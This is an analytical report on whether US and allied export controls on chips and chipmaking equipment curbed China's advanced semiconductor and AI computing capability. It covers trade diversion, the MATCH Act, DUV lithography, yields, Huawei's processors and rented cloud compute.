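Across all types of chip, American companies' share of Chinese purchases fell only slightly, from 53.4 per cent in 2022, according to CSIS, to 50.7 per cent in 2024, according to ITIF. But China's share of world chip purchases fell from 31.4 to 24 per cent over the same period, so American sales in China shrank from 16.8 per cent of the world market (0.314 × 0.534) to 12.2 per cent. If American companies had kept their 2022 share of Chinese purchases, their sales there would still have fallen to 12.8 per cent of the world market, so only about 0.6 points of the 4.6-point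 drop came from losing share to rivals. The rest came from China's smaller share of world purchases, which the controls themselves probably caused in part by keeping Chinese buyers out of the boom in advanced AI chips.

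## Allied controls as a test of whether the gap can be closed

In 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell to Chinese factories that American toolmakers had to refuse, because Dutch and Japanese rules were narrower than American ones. If these narrower rules explain why their sales grew, the sales should have fallen once the two governments tightened them. Sales of the restricted machines did fall, but the two companies' total sales to China kept rising into 2024 because Chinese factories bought other machines from them.

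### The Dutch and Japanese rules

EUV lithography is the one area where the gap has clearly closed. ASML, the only supplier, has shipped no EUV machines to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). One government's refusal was enough because no other company could supply the machines.

Most other chipmaking machines come from several countries, so several governments must restrict sales to close the market. Bonnet and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands introduced their 2023 controls in agreement with the US administration. Both governments require a licence for each restricted sale, so the effect depends on how many licences they grant.

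| Start | Government | Newly restricted | Still on sale without that licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of machine | Types not on the list, probably including older lithography machines |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | The most advanced DUV immersion machines | Older immersion models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | DUV machines that print without water |

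After each new allied control in 2023, Chinese factories bought more of the equipment they could still get, such as Japanese step-and-repeat aligners and ASML's older NXT:1980i. The extra sales went to the same country that had lost the restricted ones, and in ASML's case to the same company.

The 2024 change was smaller than it looks because ASML already needed a licence to sell this class of DUV machine to China. The American claim over the machines lapsed once the Dutch had their own control, so ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. China's share of ASML's equipment sales dropped in the following quarter, but this is weak evidence that the Dutch were stricter, since most of the drop was reversed within a year and ASML's total sales to China fell only slightly in 2025. Either the Dutch approved many of the applications or Chinese factories found enough other ASML machines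 to buy.

The stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If that is right, more than half of the machines arrived after the first Dutch DUV control took effect.

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that multilateral controls may work better than unilateral ones, but their estimates do not directly support this. Third-country equipment exports rose more after November 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands had already begun to align with the United States, than after October 2022. The months of warning before the allied controls probably encouraged early buying, and the narrow control lists left much equipment unrestricted. The data end in August 2024, just before the second Dutch step, so they cover only the first and weakest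 stage of allied alignment.

### Factories and servicing

American and allied rules differ in more than their lists. An American company needs a licence to sell any item under US rules to a Chinese factory that it knows makes advanced chips, whereas the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 restrict particular machines. Tokyo Electron could therefore sell an unlisted etcher to a factory that Lam had to turn away, even if the two etchers were equally good. This helps explain why the American companies' sales to restricted Chinese firms fell between 2022 and 2024 while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron rose.

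Servicing is the other large gap. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining machines in China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, even for models they would no longer license for sale, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Lithography and etching machines need constant attention, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate them and replace worn parts.

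Most of this servicing is not trade diversion, because an ASML engineer who repairs an ASML scanner has not taken work from an American company. But it could cause some diversion, since a factory choosing between a Lam etcher and a Tokyo Electron one has a good reason to pick the supplier whose engineers can still repair the machine.

### Suppliers that US rules reach

US rules restrict some foreign suppliers much more than others. If these restrictions reduce diversion, exports to China should have grown least from the economies most exposed to them. Taiwan fits this pattern. Its sales of both chips and equipment to China fell, while equipment sales from the EU and Japan rose steeply. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the fall to Taiwan's exposure to US rules and its political alignment with Washington.

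This explanation is convincing for chips, because Taiwan's factories use American tools and the October 2022 rules covered the advanced chips they make. It is weaker for equipment, because the broad versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines date from December 2024, after the study's data end. For most of the period, a Taiwanese toolmaker was therefore not obviously more exposed to American controls than a Japanese one. Singapore should also be one of the more exposed places, since American toolmakers build machines there, yet its equipment exports to China nearly doubled.

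South Korea falls in between. Its equipment exports to China did not change significantly, and some of those machines probably went to Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, which US rules treated more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. The two studies of Korean chips find that the value of memory exports to China fell after October 2022, but mostly because prices fell. A comparison of so few economies, with such different products, cannot settle whether allied controls can close the gap.

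Huawei is a better case because it allows a comparison between customers of the same suppliers. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule in August 2020, Samsung and SK Hynix apparently stopped shipping to Huawei but kept selling memory to other Chinese companies. Kim and Cho found that Korean memory exports to China were about a third higher after that date, so the rule seems to have cut off Huawei without cutting off other Chinese buyers. A Chinese phone maker that took Huawei's customers could buy the same Korean memory.

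### Russia, which faced a coalition

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most chip suppliers, including the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, acted together to restrict sales to Russia. Some of the American measures against China also named Russia, so Bonnet and colleagues could estimate the effect on both countries in one regression. They added countries under US arms embargoes, such as Iran and Myanmar, as a third group.

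The table converts their coefficients into percentages.

| Change in exports of targeted goods | To China | To Russia | To other embargoed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from third countries | 0% | −93% | −40% (not significant) |
| Equipment from third countries | +66% | −99% | +89% (not significant) |
| Chips from the United States | −22% (weakly significant) | +26% (not significant) | −27% (not significant) |

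The standard errors for Russia are large, but even the smallest fall within the 95 per cent interval is 77 per cent for chips and 96 per cent for equipment. The estimates for the other embargoed countries are too imprecise to be useful, perhaps because those countries buy few of these goods.

The estimated effect in the bottom row is close to zero even though American processor shipments to Russia almost stopped in 2022. The regression compares targeted goods with other goods going to the same country, and American exports of nearly everything to Russia collapsed, so the comparison goods fell about as fast as the targeted ones. The 93 per cent fall in third-country chips is also relative to other goods in the chip supply chain, so the total fall was probably larger.

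Bonnet and colleagues warn against attributing the collapse to the American chip controls, because the sanctions that followed the invasion overlap with them. They suggest that the controls "may have marginally contributed". Even this may overstate the controls' effect, because most of the chip codes came under control only in August 2022 or later, when the sanctions had been in force for months, and the regression's "before" period includes all the pre-war years. Russia had also lost access to many Western banks and shipping companies, and many foreign firms had left the country. A coalition that restricted only chips would probably have achieved less.

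The estimates, including the 93 per cent figure, also omit the suppliers that were most likely to fill the gap, because China is not among the study's exporters. China did not join the sanctions, and dealers in mainland China and Hong Kong kept selling to Russia. Some sold Chinese chips, which is trade diversion, and others resold Western chips that the coalition had restricted, which is illegal re-routing.

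Higher prices can also make replacement look larger in dollars than it is in chips. In an invented example, Russia's yearly chip purchases from the coalition fall from $100 million to $7 million, while Chinese and Hong Kong dealers sell it $60 million more than before at double the old price. The dealers have replaced 65 per cent of the lost sales by value but only 32 per cent by number of chips. Hayakawa found that the unit price of American processors going to Russia rose about fifteenfold, which suggests that scarcity raised prices a great deal, although the few processors still arriving may have been different models.

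The Russian case is also weak evidence of whether allies would do the same to China. The United States was already exporting none of the targeted machines to Russia before the controls, and losing the Russian market cost toolmakers almost nothing. But China accounted for 39 per cent of the five largest toolmakers' sales in 2024.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is trying to close the remaining gap by law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to their companies' machines.

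The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with a later, revised version that its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered for the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after enactment | 240 days |
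| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing machines at listed factories | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed |
| Machines covered | Those that China cannot make well enough or in large enough numbers | Much the same, with a looser definition of "enough" |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both versions restrict sales by machine and by factory. The machine rule covers every buyer in China except existing foreign-owned factories. The Senate bill applies it to all DUV immersion machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. The factory rule would bar anyone from selling any covered item, even a basic one, to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, or to any plant belonging to SMIC, the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, or a Chinese toolmaker. The Senate bill adds Huawei and Hua Hong, another large chipmaker. Under the factory rule,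 Tokyo Electron would face the same restriction as Lam at the factory that had to do without Lam's etcher.

Servicing has a broad definition in both texts. It covers repairs, calibration, training and software updates, including those that engineers carry out remotely.

The fallback to US rules would cover nearly every modern machine, since both versions would apply to foreign equipment that contains any controlled American content or a chip made with American tools. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly, by restricting the American parts that a Dutch or Japanese machine needs. ChinaTalk explains that if ASML or Tokyo Electron disobeyed, Washington could fine them or cut them off from American technology. The department could lift the controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

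Which machines are covered depends on a version of the old foreign availability test, under which regulators considered whether the buyer could get a comparable item from any source outside the United States. The MATCH Act counts only Chinese producers, on the assumption that the allies will be bound. Under the Senate bill, a machine stays off the list if Chinese companies can supply 75 per cent of demand from the restricted countries and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use the Chinese model. Few Chinese machines would meet both conditions. The bill would therefore leave Chinese toolmakers as the main remaining source of diversion.

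As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law. It has advanced through Congress as follows:

- Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.
- By late August the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, and three right-leaning groups were urging House leaders to keep it, as reported by Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*.
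- On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final defence package. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, Eastland reports.

Both houses still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it. The Act's chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades. The Trump administration had given technical comments on the Act by November but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

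The final deadline will be uncertain until Congress publishes the text. Most press reports, including Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), give the Senate's 150 days. The Hindustan Times gives eight months, which matches the House amendment. Eastland reports that negotiators softened the servicing provisions, so that companies would need US permission instead of facing an outright ban, which is also closer to the House text.

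Either deadline would give Chinese factories time to stock up. ASML sold China about 90 immersion machines in 2024. At that rate, Chinese factories could buy 37 more in 150 days and 59 in 240 days, or 74 with the House extension, if ASML can build them. To extend the deadline under either version, officials must explain how they are preventing stockpiling, but neither version specifies how they should prevent it during the original deadline.

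### The case for the Act and the objections

The bill's sponsors argue mainly from trade diversion. Zhang reports that they want to stop Chinese companies from getting around American controls by buying comparable equipment from other countries, and to make toolmakers compete on equal terms. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) also presents the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. ChinaTalk says the Act would also prevent a future president from loosening the controls alone.

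The evidence on company sales gives this case some support, especially for restricted Chinese firms. The sponsors have a weaker case if they expect the Act to return large sales to American companies, because it would also tighten controls on American toolmakers, and most of ASML's growth came from machines that no American company makes. The benefit would have to come from China getting fewer machines.

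The Dutch government mainly objects to the fallback. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The Dutch prefer to judge licences case by case, and on 25 November their foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the Act. Germany has objected too, and the European Commission opposes the Act. Supporters reply that the fallback applies only if diplomacy fails, and the Senate bill itself calls a negotiated agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". This does not answer the Dutch objection, because a negotiation backed by a penalty is still coercive.

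European politicians also see a double standard, because Washington has let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China while asking Europe to give up sales of machines. The complaint was fair for most of 2026, but it would be weaker if the whole defence package passed. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months.

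ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, and its chief executive have both argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines, a claim the House committee on China disputes. Dassen also warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, IO+ reports. ASML's revenue from China in 2025 was about €9.5 billion, of which about €8.1 billion came from equipment and about €1.4 billion, or 4 per cent of the company's total revenue, came from servicing and upgrades. Dassen's estimate must therefore include most of the new machines that Chinese customers would stop buying.

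The loss would also be smaller than it would have been in 2023. ASML expects demand to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028, so it could probably sell many of the machines meant for China to customers elsewhere. Servicing revenue would be harder to replace, because the machines that need servicing are already in China.

The biggest dispute is over whether ending servicing would stop Chinese factories. Without ASML's maintenance, their yields (the share of usable chips on each wafer) would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers who maintain ASML's machines are Chinese and would still be available, perhaps for higher pay. Spare parts would be a bigger problem, particularly the lasers that DUV machines use as light sources, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton, though the Chinese company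 Beijing RSLaser might supply some replacements. The Hindustan Times cites a lithography specialist who expects that a Chinese company would hire ASML's local staff and take its machines apart to learn from them.

The parts argument seems stronger, because a company can hire an engineer more quickly than it can learn to make a precise laser. Much would therefore depend on whether the Commerce Department enforces the rules against parts suppliers as well as toolmakers. If the department grants most servicing licences under the softened text, the Act would mainly affect new machines, and IO+ reports that China's memory makers have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

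## Did the targeted capability fall?

American officials wanted to hold back China's advanced chips and AI computing, and import totals measure neither. An unused DUV machine adds as much to the trade figures as one that prints AI processors. How far the extra equipment purchases weakened the controls therefore depends on what Chinese factories made with the machines. Those factories were making more advanced chips in 2026 than in 2022, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI processors for 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

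### From machine to computing power

A purchased machine adds to China's AI computing only if every later step also works.

| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A machine runs in an advanced factory | Installation, spare parts, regular servicing | It stays in storage, breaks down or prints ordinary chips |
| The factory finishes a wafer | Over 80 lithography steps, with etching, coating and inspection between them | The factory lacks another kind of machine, or repeated exposures use up its time |
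| The wafer yields working dies, the separate chips cut from it | Few defects, precise alignment | Most dies have a fault |
| A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a processor | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | There is too little memory, or the package fails |
| A data centre runs the processors | Fast connections, good software | Processors sit idle waiting for data |

The scarcest item sets the output, so extra lithography machines add nothing in a year when memory runs short.

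Officials can easily lose track of the first step, because the same machine can print both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) told Congress that the Dutch government let ASML sell its NXT:1980i machine to certain Chinese firms for making older chips, and that the firms then stockpiled the machines or moved them to advanced production lines. The last step, training a model, can fail even when the hardware exists. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's processors, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

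### Printing fine lines with DUV light

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is given by a formula that SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, explains:

CD = k1 × λ ÷ NA

CD is the width of the line, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA describes how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 depends on the factory's process and cannot go below 0.25. DUV immersion machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so the narrowest possible line is about 36 nm. ASML rates the NXT:1980i at 38 nm. The gaps between lines must be as wide as the lines, so a single exposure can place lines no closer than about 76 nm from centre to centre.

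Factories can make finer patterns in two ways. They can expose the same layer several times, placing each pattern in the gaps left by the one before. Or they can print widely spaced lines, coat them with a thin film, and etch away everything except the film on the two sides of each line. This leaves two finer lines for each printed one, and a second round makes four. The second method moves much of the extra work to deposition and etching machines, which Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron all sell. A Chinese factory without EUV therefore needs more of the machines that a Japanese supplier could provide in place of an American one.

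SMIC uses these methods heavily. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. Its finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, which is consistent with two rounds of splitting (76 ÷ 4 = 19 nm at best). Wires in the next two layers are 38 and 40 nm apart, which is consistent with one round (76 ÷ 2 = 38 nm at best).

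The result has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about as dense as N6, an older process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has 108 million. The process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next processors reaches about 224 million. Huawei's phone processor performs about as well as those in the best Android phones of three years ago. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

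The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. It also reports that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 per cent. If the extra cost is per wafer and SMIC gets half as many good dies from each, a good die costs SMIC about three times as much as it costs TSMC.

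### What a 40 per cent yield means

The Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on DUV machines at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. The insiders are unnamed, and the article doesn't give the size of the chip, which matters a great deal. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one from the same wafer. In the simplest model the yield is

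Y = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the average number of defects per square centimetre.

Suppose the 80 and 40 per cent yields both refer to the die in Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor, which measures about 400 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 of these dies, of which 114 would work at 80 per cent yield and 57 at 40 per cent. Each processor uses two dies, so a wafer would supply enough for 57 processors at the higher yield and 28 at the lower. The difference in defects is larger than the difference in yield. A 40 per cent yield implies 0.23 defects per square centimetre and an 80 per cent yield 0.056, so SMIC's wafers would have about four times as many defects.

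The same defect rates give very different results for other dies:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Good dies, 0.23 defects per cm² | Good dies, 0.056 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 459 | 335 (73%) | 425 (93%) |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 57 (40%) | 114 (80%) |
| Ascend 910C, the 2025 model | 665 | 80 | 17 (22%) | 55 (69%) |

The 40 per cent figure is therefore compatible with the Institute's 20 per cent, which could be for a larger die or a newer process. It is also close to Epoch AI's illustration, which assumes a 70 per cent yield for the phone processor. None of these figures is a measurement from SMIC, but together they make a yield of around 40 per cent plausible for a mid-sized AI die. Real yields can be somewhat higher than the model's, because designers often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

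Epoch AI thinks Huawei likely moved from two large dies in the 910C to two smaller ones in the 950 because of yield. Smaller dies waste less of each wafer but also hold less computing power.

### How many DUV machines China has

The Hindustan Times' count of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese factories probably comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favours a ban on sales of immersion machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, the centre counts 343 immersion machines that Chinese chipmakers imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. The count excludes machines at foreign-owned factories in China and older DUV machines that print without water. About 270 of the 343 are NXT:1980i models, and 28 are more advanced models that have needed a Dutch licence since 2023.

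The centre's figures of about 90 machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025 are plausible but uncertain. Tom's Hardware points out that ASML's published accounts cannot confirm them. The 2024 figure matches the ASML sales records that the House Select Committee on the CCP published, but there is no similar check for 2025. If those records include machines for Samsung's or SK Hynix's factories in China, the true 2024 number for Chinese chipmakers is a little lower.

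Nobody outside the industry knows how many of the machines are running. *Lithography War* (lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, gives an estimate of 350 in operation, but the import count cannot confirm that figure.

China's stock of immersion machines is much larger than its current output of advanced chips requires. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one NXT:1980i could in theory expose 2.4 million wafers a year. Suppose each advanced wafer needs 100 immersion exposures, which is probably too many because simpler machines can print the coarser layers. Making 60,000 advanced wafers a month would then take 72 million exposures a year, which 30 machines could do at full speed, or 60 at half speed. China had about 110 immersion machines before the buying surge of 2023, although memory makers and factories for older chips also needed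 them.

Chinese toolmakers will not add much to the stock soon. They plan to make five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a press report carried by Euronext, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. Analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese immersion machines to be used in high-volume manufacturing within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

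### SMIC's advanced wafers

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ by a factor of more than two. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative. But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites a February 2026 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that put the whole country's output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) adds that some of Nikkei's sources spoke of another 500,000 by 2030.

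Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis counts the factories' capacity and Nikkei counts their actual output. A factory with new machines can take a long time to reach its planned output.

A third figure supports the lower estimate but looks doubtful. UBS puts China's capacity for all chips at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. That would leave far less for 7 nm. The Hindustan Times, however, reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. If both were right, world output of 28 nm wafers would be no more than 75,000 a month, which seems far too low for chips used in most cars and household electronics.

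Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can reportedly make 7 nm chips too and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Having another producer weakens any control aimed at SMIC by name.

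Further progress will be harder. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current machines. But Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could still raise its transistor density by about a fifth in its next process, which would match the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020, and raise it further in the one after that. Each step would need more exposures, cost more and leave less room for error.

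### Huawei's processors and the memory they need

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors (a 2022 model) that could do the same arithmetic. Huawei's 1.5 million processors equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Even using the high end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei reaches only 6 per cent of Nvidia's total. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's relative capability, since it leaves out software.

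Huawei needs few wafers to make these processors. If each processor uses two dies, a fifth of the packages fail, and SMIC makes every die at the 40 per cent defect rate above, the year's output takes about 9,000 wafers a month. That is less than half of Nikkei's upper limit for Chinese wafer output, though Huawei's phones also need wafers. A better yield would make the processors cheaper but would not necessarily increase the number made by much.

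Memory is the scarcer input. Epoch AI divides the 2026 total by where the memory comes from:

| Processor | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and on smuggling, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, but CXMT is forecast to expand from about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

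The December 2024 rule on HBM left Chinese buyers with no lawful foreign supplier, so no third-country company could openly take over the trade. It covered all three big producers, the American company Micron and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM before the deadline, and some smuggled it afterwards. Huawei redesigned half of its 2026 processors around slower memory. These responses kept production growing for two years.

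Huawei's 2025 output is also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. A teardown of Huawei's 910C processor found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Because of this illegal re-routing, counting only finished processors would make SMIC look more capable than it was.

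### China's computing against America's

In October 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China had around 1 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power and the United States had more than 30 million. The Chinese figure covers only Chinese-designed chips, so it excludes the Nvidia processors that Chinese companies bought lawfully or smuggled in. It is also rough, as no official total exists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces two separate attempts to estimate the total, one that counts chips from every source and one that works backwards from what Chinese AI models need to run.

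Chinese companies also rent computing in other countries. Zakaria estimates that they can access almost a million more H100-equivalents in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates around 670,000 from press reports and company statements, though nobody knows the true amount. On either estimate, renting adds more than 50% to the computing that China gets from its own chips.

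The contracts are large and, until recently, were clearly legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology group, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors, or $80,000 each. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models on Nvidia processors in South-East Asia. Many customers reserve capacity for five to seven years. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Members of Congress were already considering limits on remote access in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The US rule of November 2026 now covers part of this trade.

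Export figures for China exclude the processors that Chinese firms rent abroad, because those count as exports to the countries that host them. A study that compares chip sales to China with sales elsewhere would overstate the effect of the controls, because the rented processors add to sales elsewhere.

Rented computing gives China less security than its own. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues in the ChinaTalk interview that the United States could cut off access to rented processors at any moment but has very little influence over chips that China makes itself. That difference would matter to a government planning for a conflict, though perhaps not to a company that needs to train a model this year.

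### The Joint Research Centre's production figures

Bonnet and colleagues tried to measure the effect inside China using production data from TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm. China's share of world semiconductor output fell slightly after the American measures of October 2022 and November 2023, but rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. They link the rise to new factories that the government had planned long before, and conclude that the controls caused no large or lasting fall in that share.

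An 18-point rise in China's share of world wafer output in one year is hard to believe. If China made 20 of every 100 wafers at the start of the year and other countries' output stayed the same, it would have had to make 49 to reach 38 per cent, almost two and a half times as many. An 18-point rise from any starting share means that China's output at least doubled relative to everyone else's. Even if factories elsewhere cut their output by a tenth, China's would have had to grow by more than 85 per cent.

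The timing of equipment deliveries does not fit such a jump. Sales of machines to China surged only from the middle of 2023, and factories need months to install and tune new machines, so those that opened in 2023 must have bought most of theirs earlier. The share also fell, jumped and fell again within little more than a year, which looks more like changes in how busy factories were, or in how TechInsights recorded them, than like changes in capacity. No independent series of Chinese output confirms the jump, so it should carry little weight.

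Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of advanced chip production. Suppose China makes 200 of the world's 1,000 wafers, and 2 of China's are advanced. If the controls stopped production of those 2 while new factories added 50 ordinary wafers, China's share of world output would still rise from 20 to almost 24 per cent. China's real shares are nearly as uneven. It makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, but the American Enterprise Institute estimates its advanced production at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the US-led industry.

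### Two readings of the purchases

People who want tighter controls say that foreign machines kept China's advanced chipmaking going. Ball told Congress that every Huawei AI chip, and every unit of Chinese HBM those chips need, depends on ASML's immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute argues that SMIC and Huawei are repurposing machines sold for older chips and can scale up much faster than American officials expected. Brown estimates that China's present machines could bring its AI chip production to no more than about a tenth of America's by 2035, even if it used all of them to make AI chips. If China keeps importing about 90 machines a year, he thinks it might come close to parity within a decade in some scenarios.

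On the other reading, China mostly gained volume in older chips and remained as far behind the leaders as before. Epoch AI expects Huawei's processors to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as fast at arithmetic as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast by next year. lithos_graphein argues that the chips China can print with its present machines will become obsolete, which will strengthen Washington's position over time.

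The same dispute arose in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. Critics took the chip as proof that the controls had backfired. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported in 2024 that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, took it as proof that they were working, because it was "years behind what we have in the United States". The critics were comparing the chip with what China had made before, while Raimondo was comparing it with what Americans could buy.

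The second reading fits the evidence for 2026 better. SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022, before the surge in purchases, and its current advanced output needs only a small share of the machines that arrived afterwards. The first reading is right that China could not make these chips without ASML's machines. Its case is also strong for later years, because the extra machines give SMIC room to expand and help CXMT make the memory that Huawei lacks.

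Neither reading shows that trade diversion made the difference, since ASML's scanners did not replace any American product. Douglas Fuller, in the China Leadership Monitor, attributes the Mate 60 Pro's processor directly to loose American licensing, which let SMIC keep buying chipmaking equipment from the United States. Diversion matters more for etching and deposition machines, but no public record shows which company's etchers SMIC uses on its advanced lines.

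### The missing counterfactual

Whether the capability fell depends on the comparison. China's factories can make better chips than they could in 2020. Huawei, however, is worse off, because until late 2020 TSMC made its phone processors with a 5 nm process that is still denser than anything SMIC offers. Huawei lost that access because of the foreign direct product rule applied to it, not because of the later controls on chipmaking machines. Judging the policy requires comparing the chips and computing China has with what it would have had if the United States had imposed no controls, which nobody can observe.

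A good part of the 30-to-1 gap with the United States might exist even without the controls, because American companies already had a large lead in AI chips when the controls began and have spent enormous sums on data centres since. SMIC has made progress under the controls, but it might have moved faster with EUV machines and unrestricted American tools. Neither the gap nor SMIC's progress is therefore enough to show whether the controls reduced China's capability.

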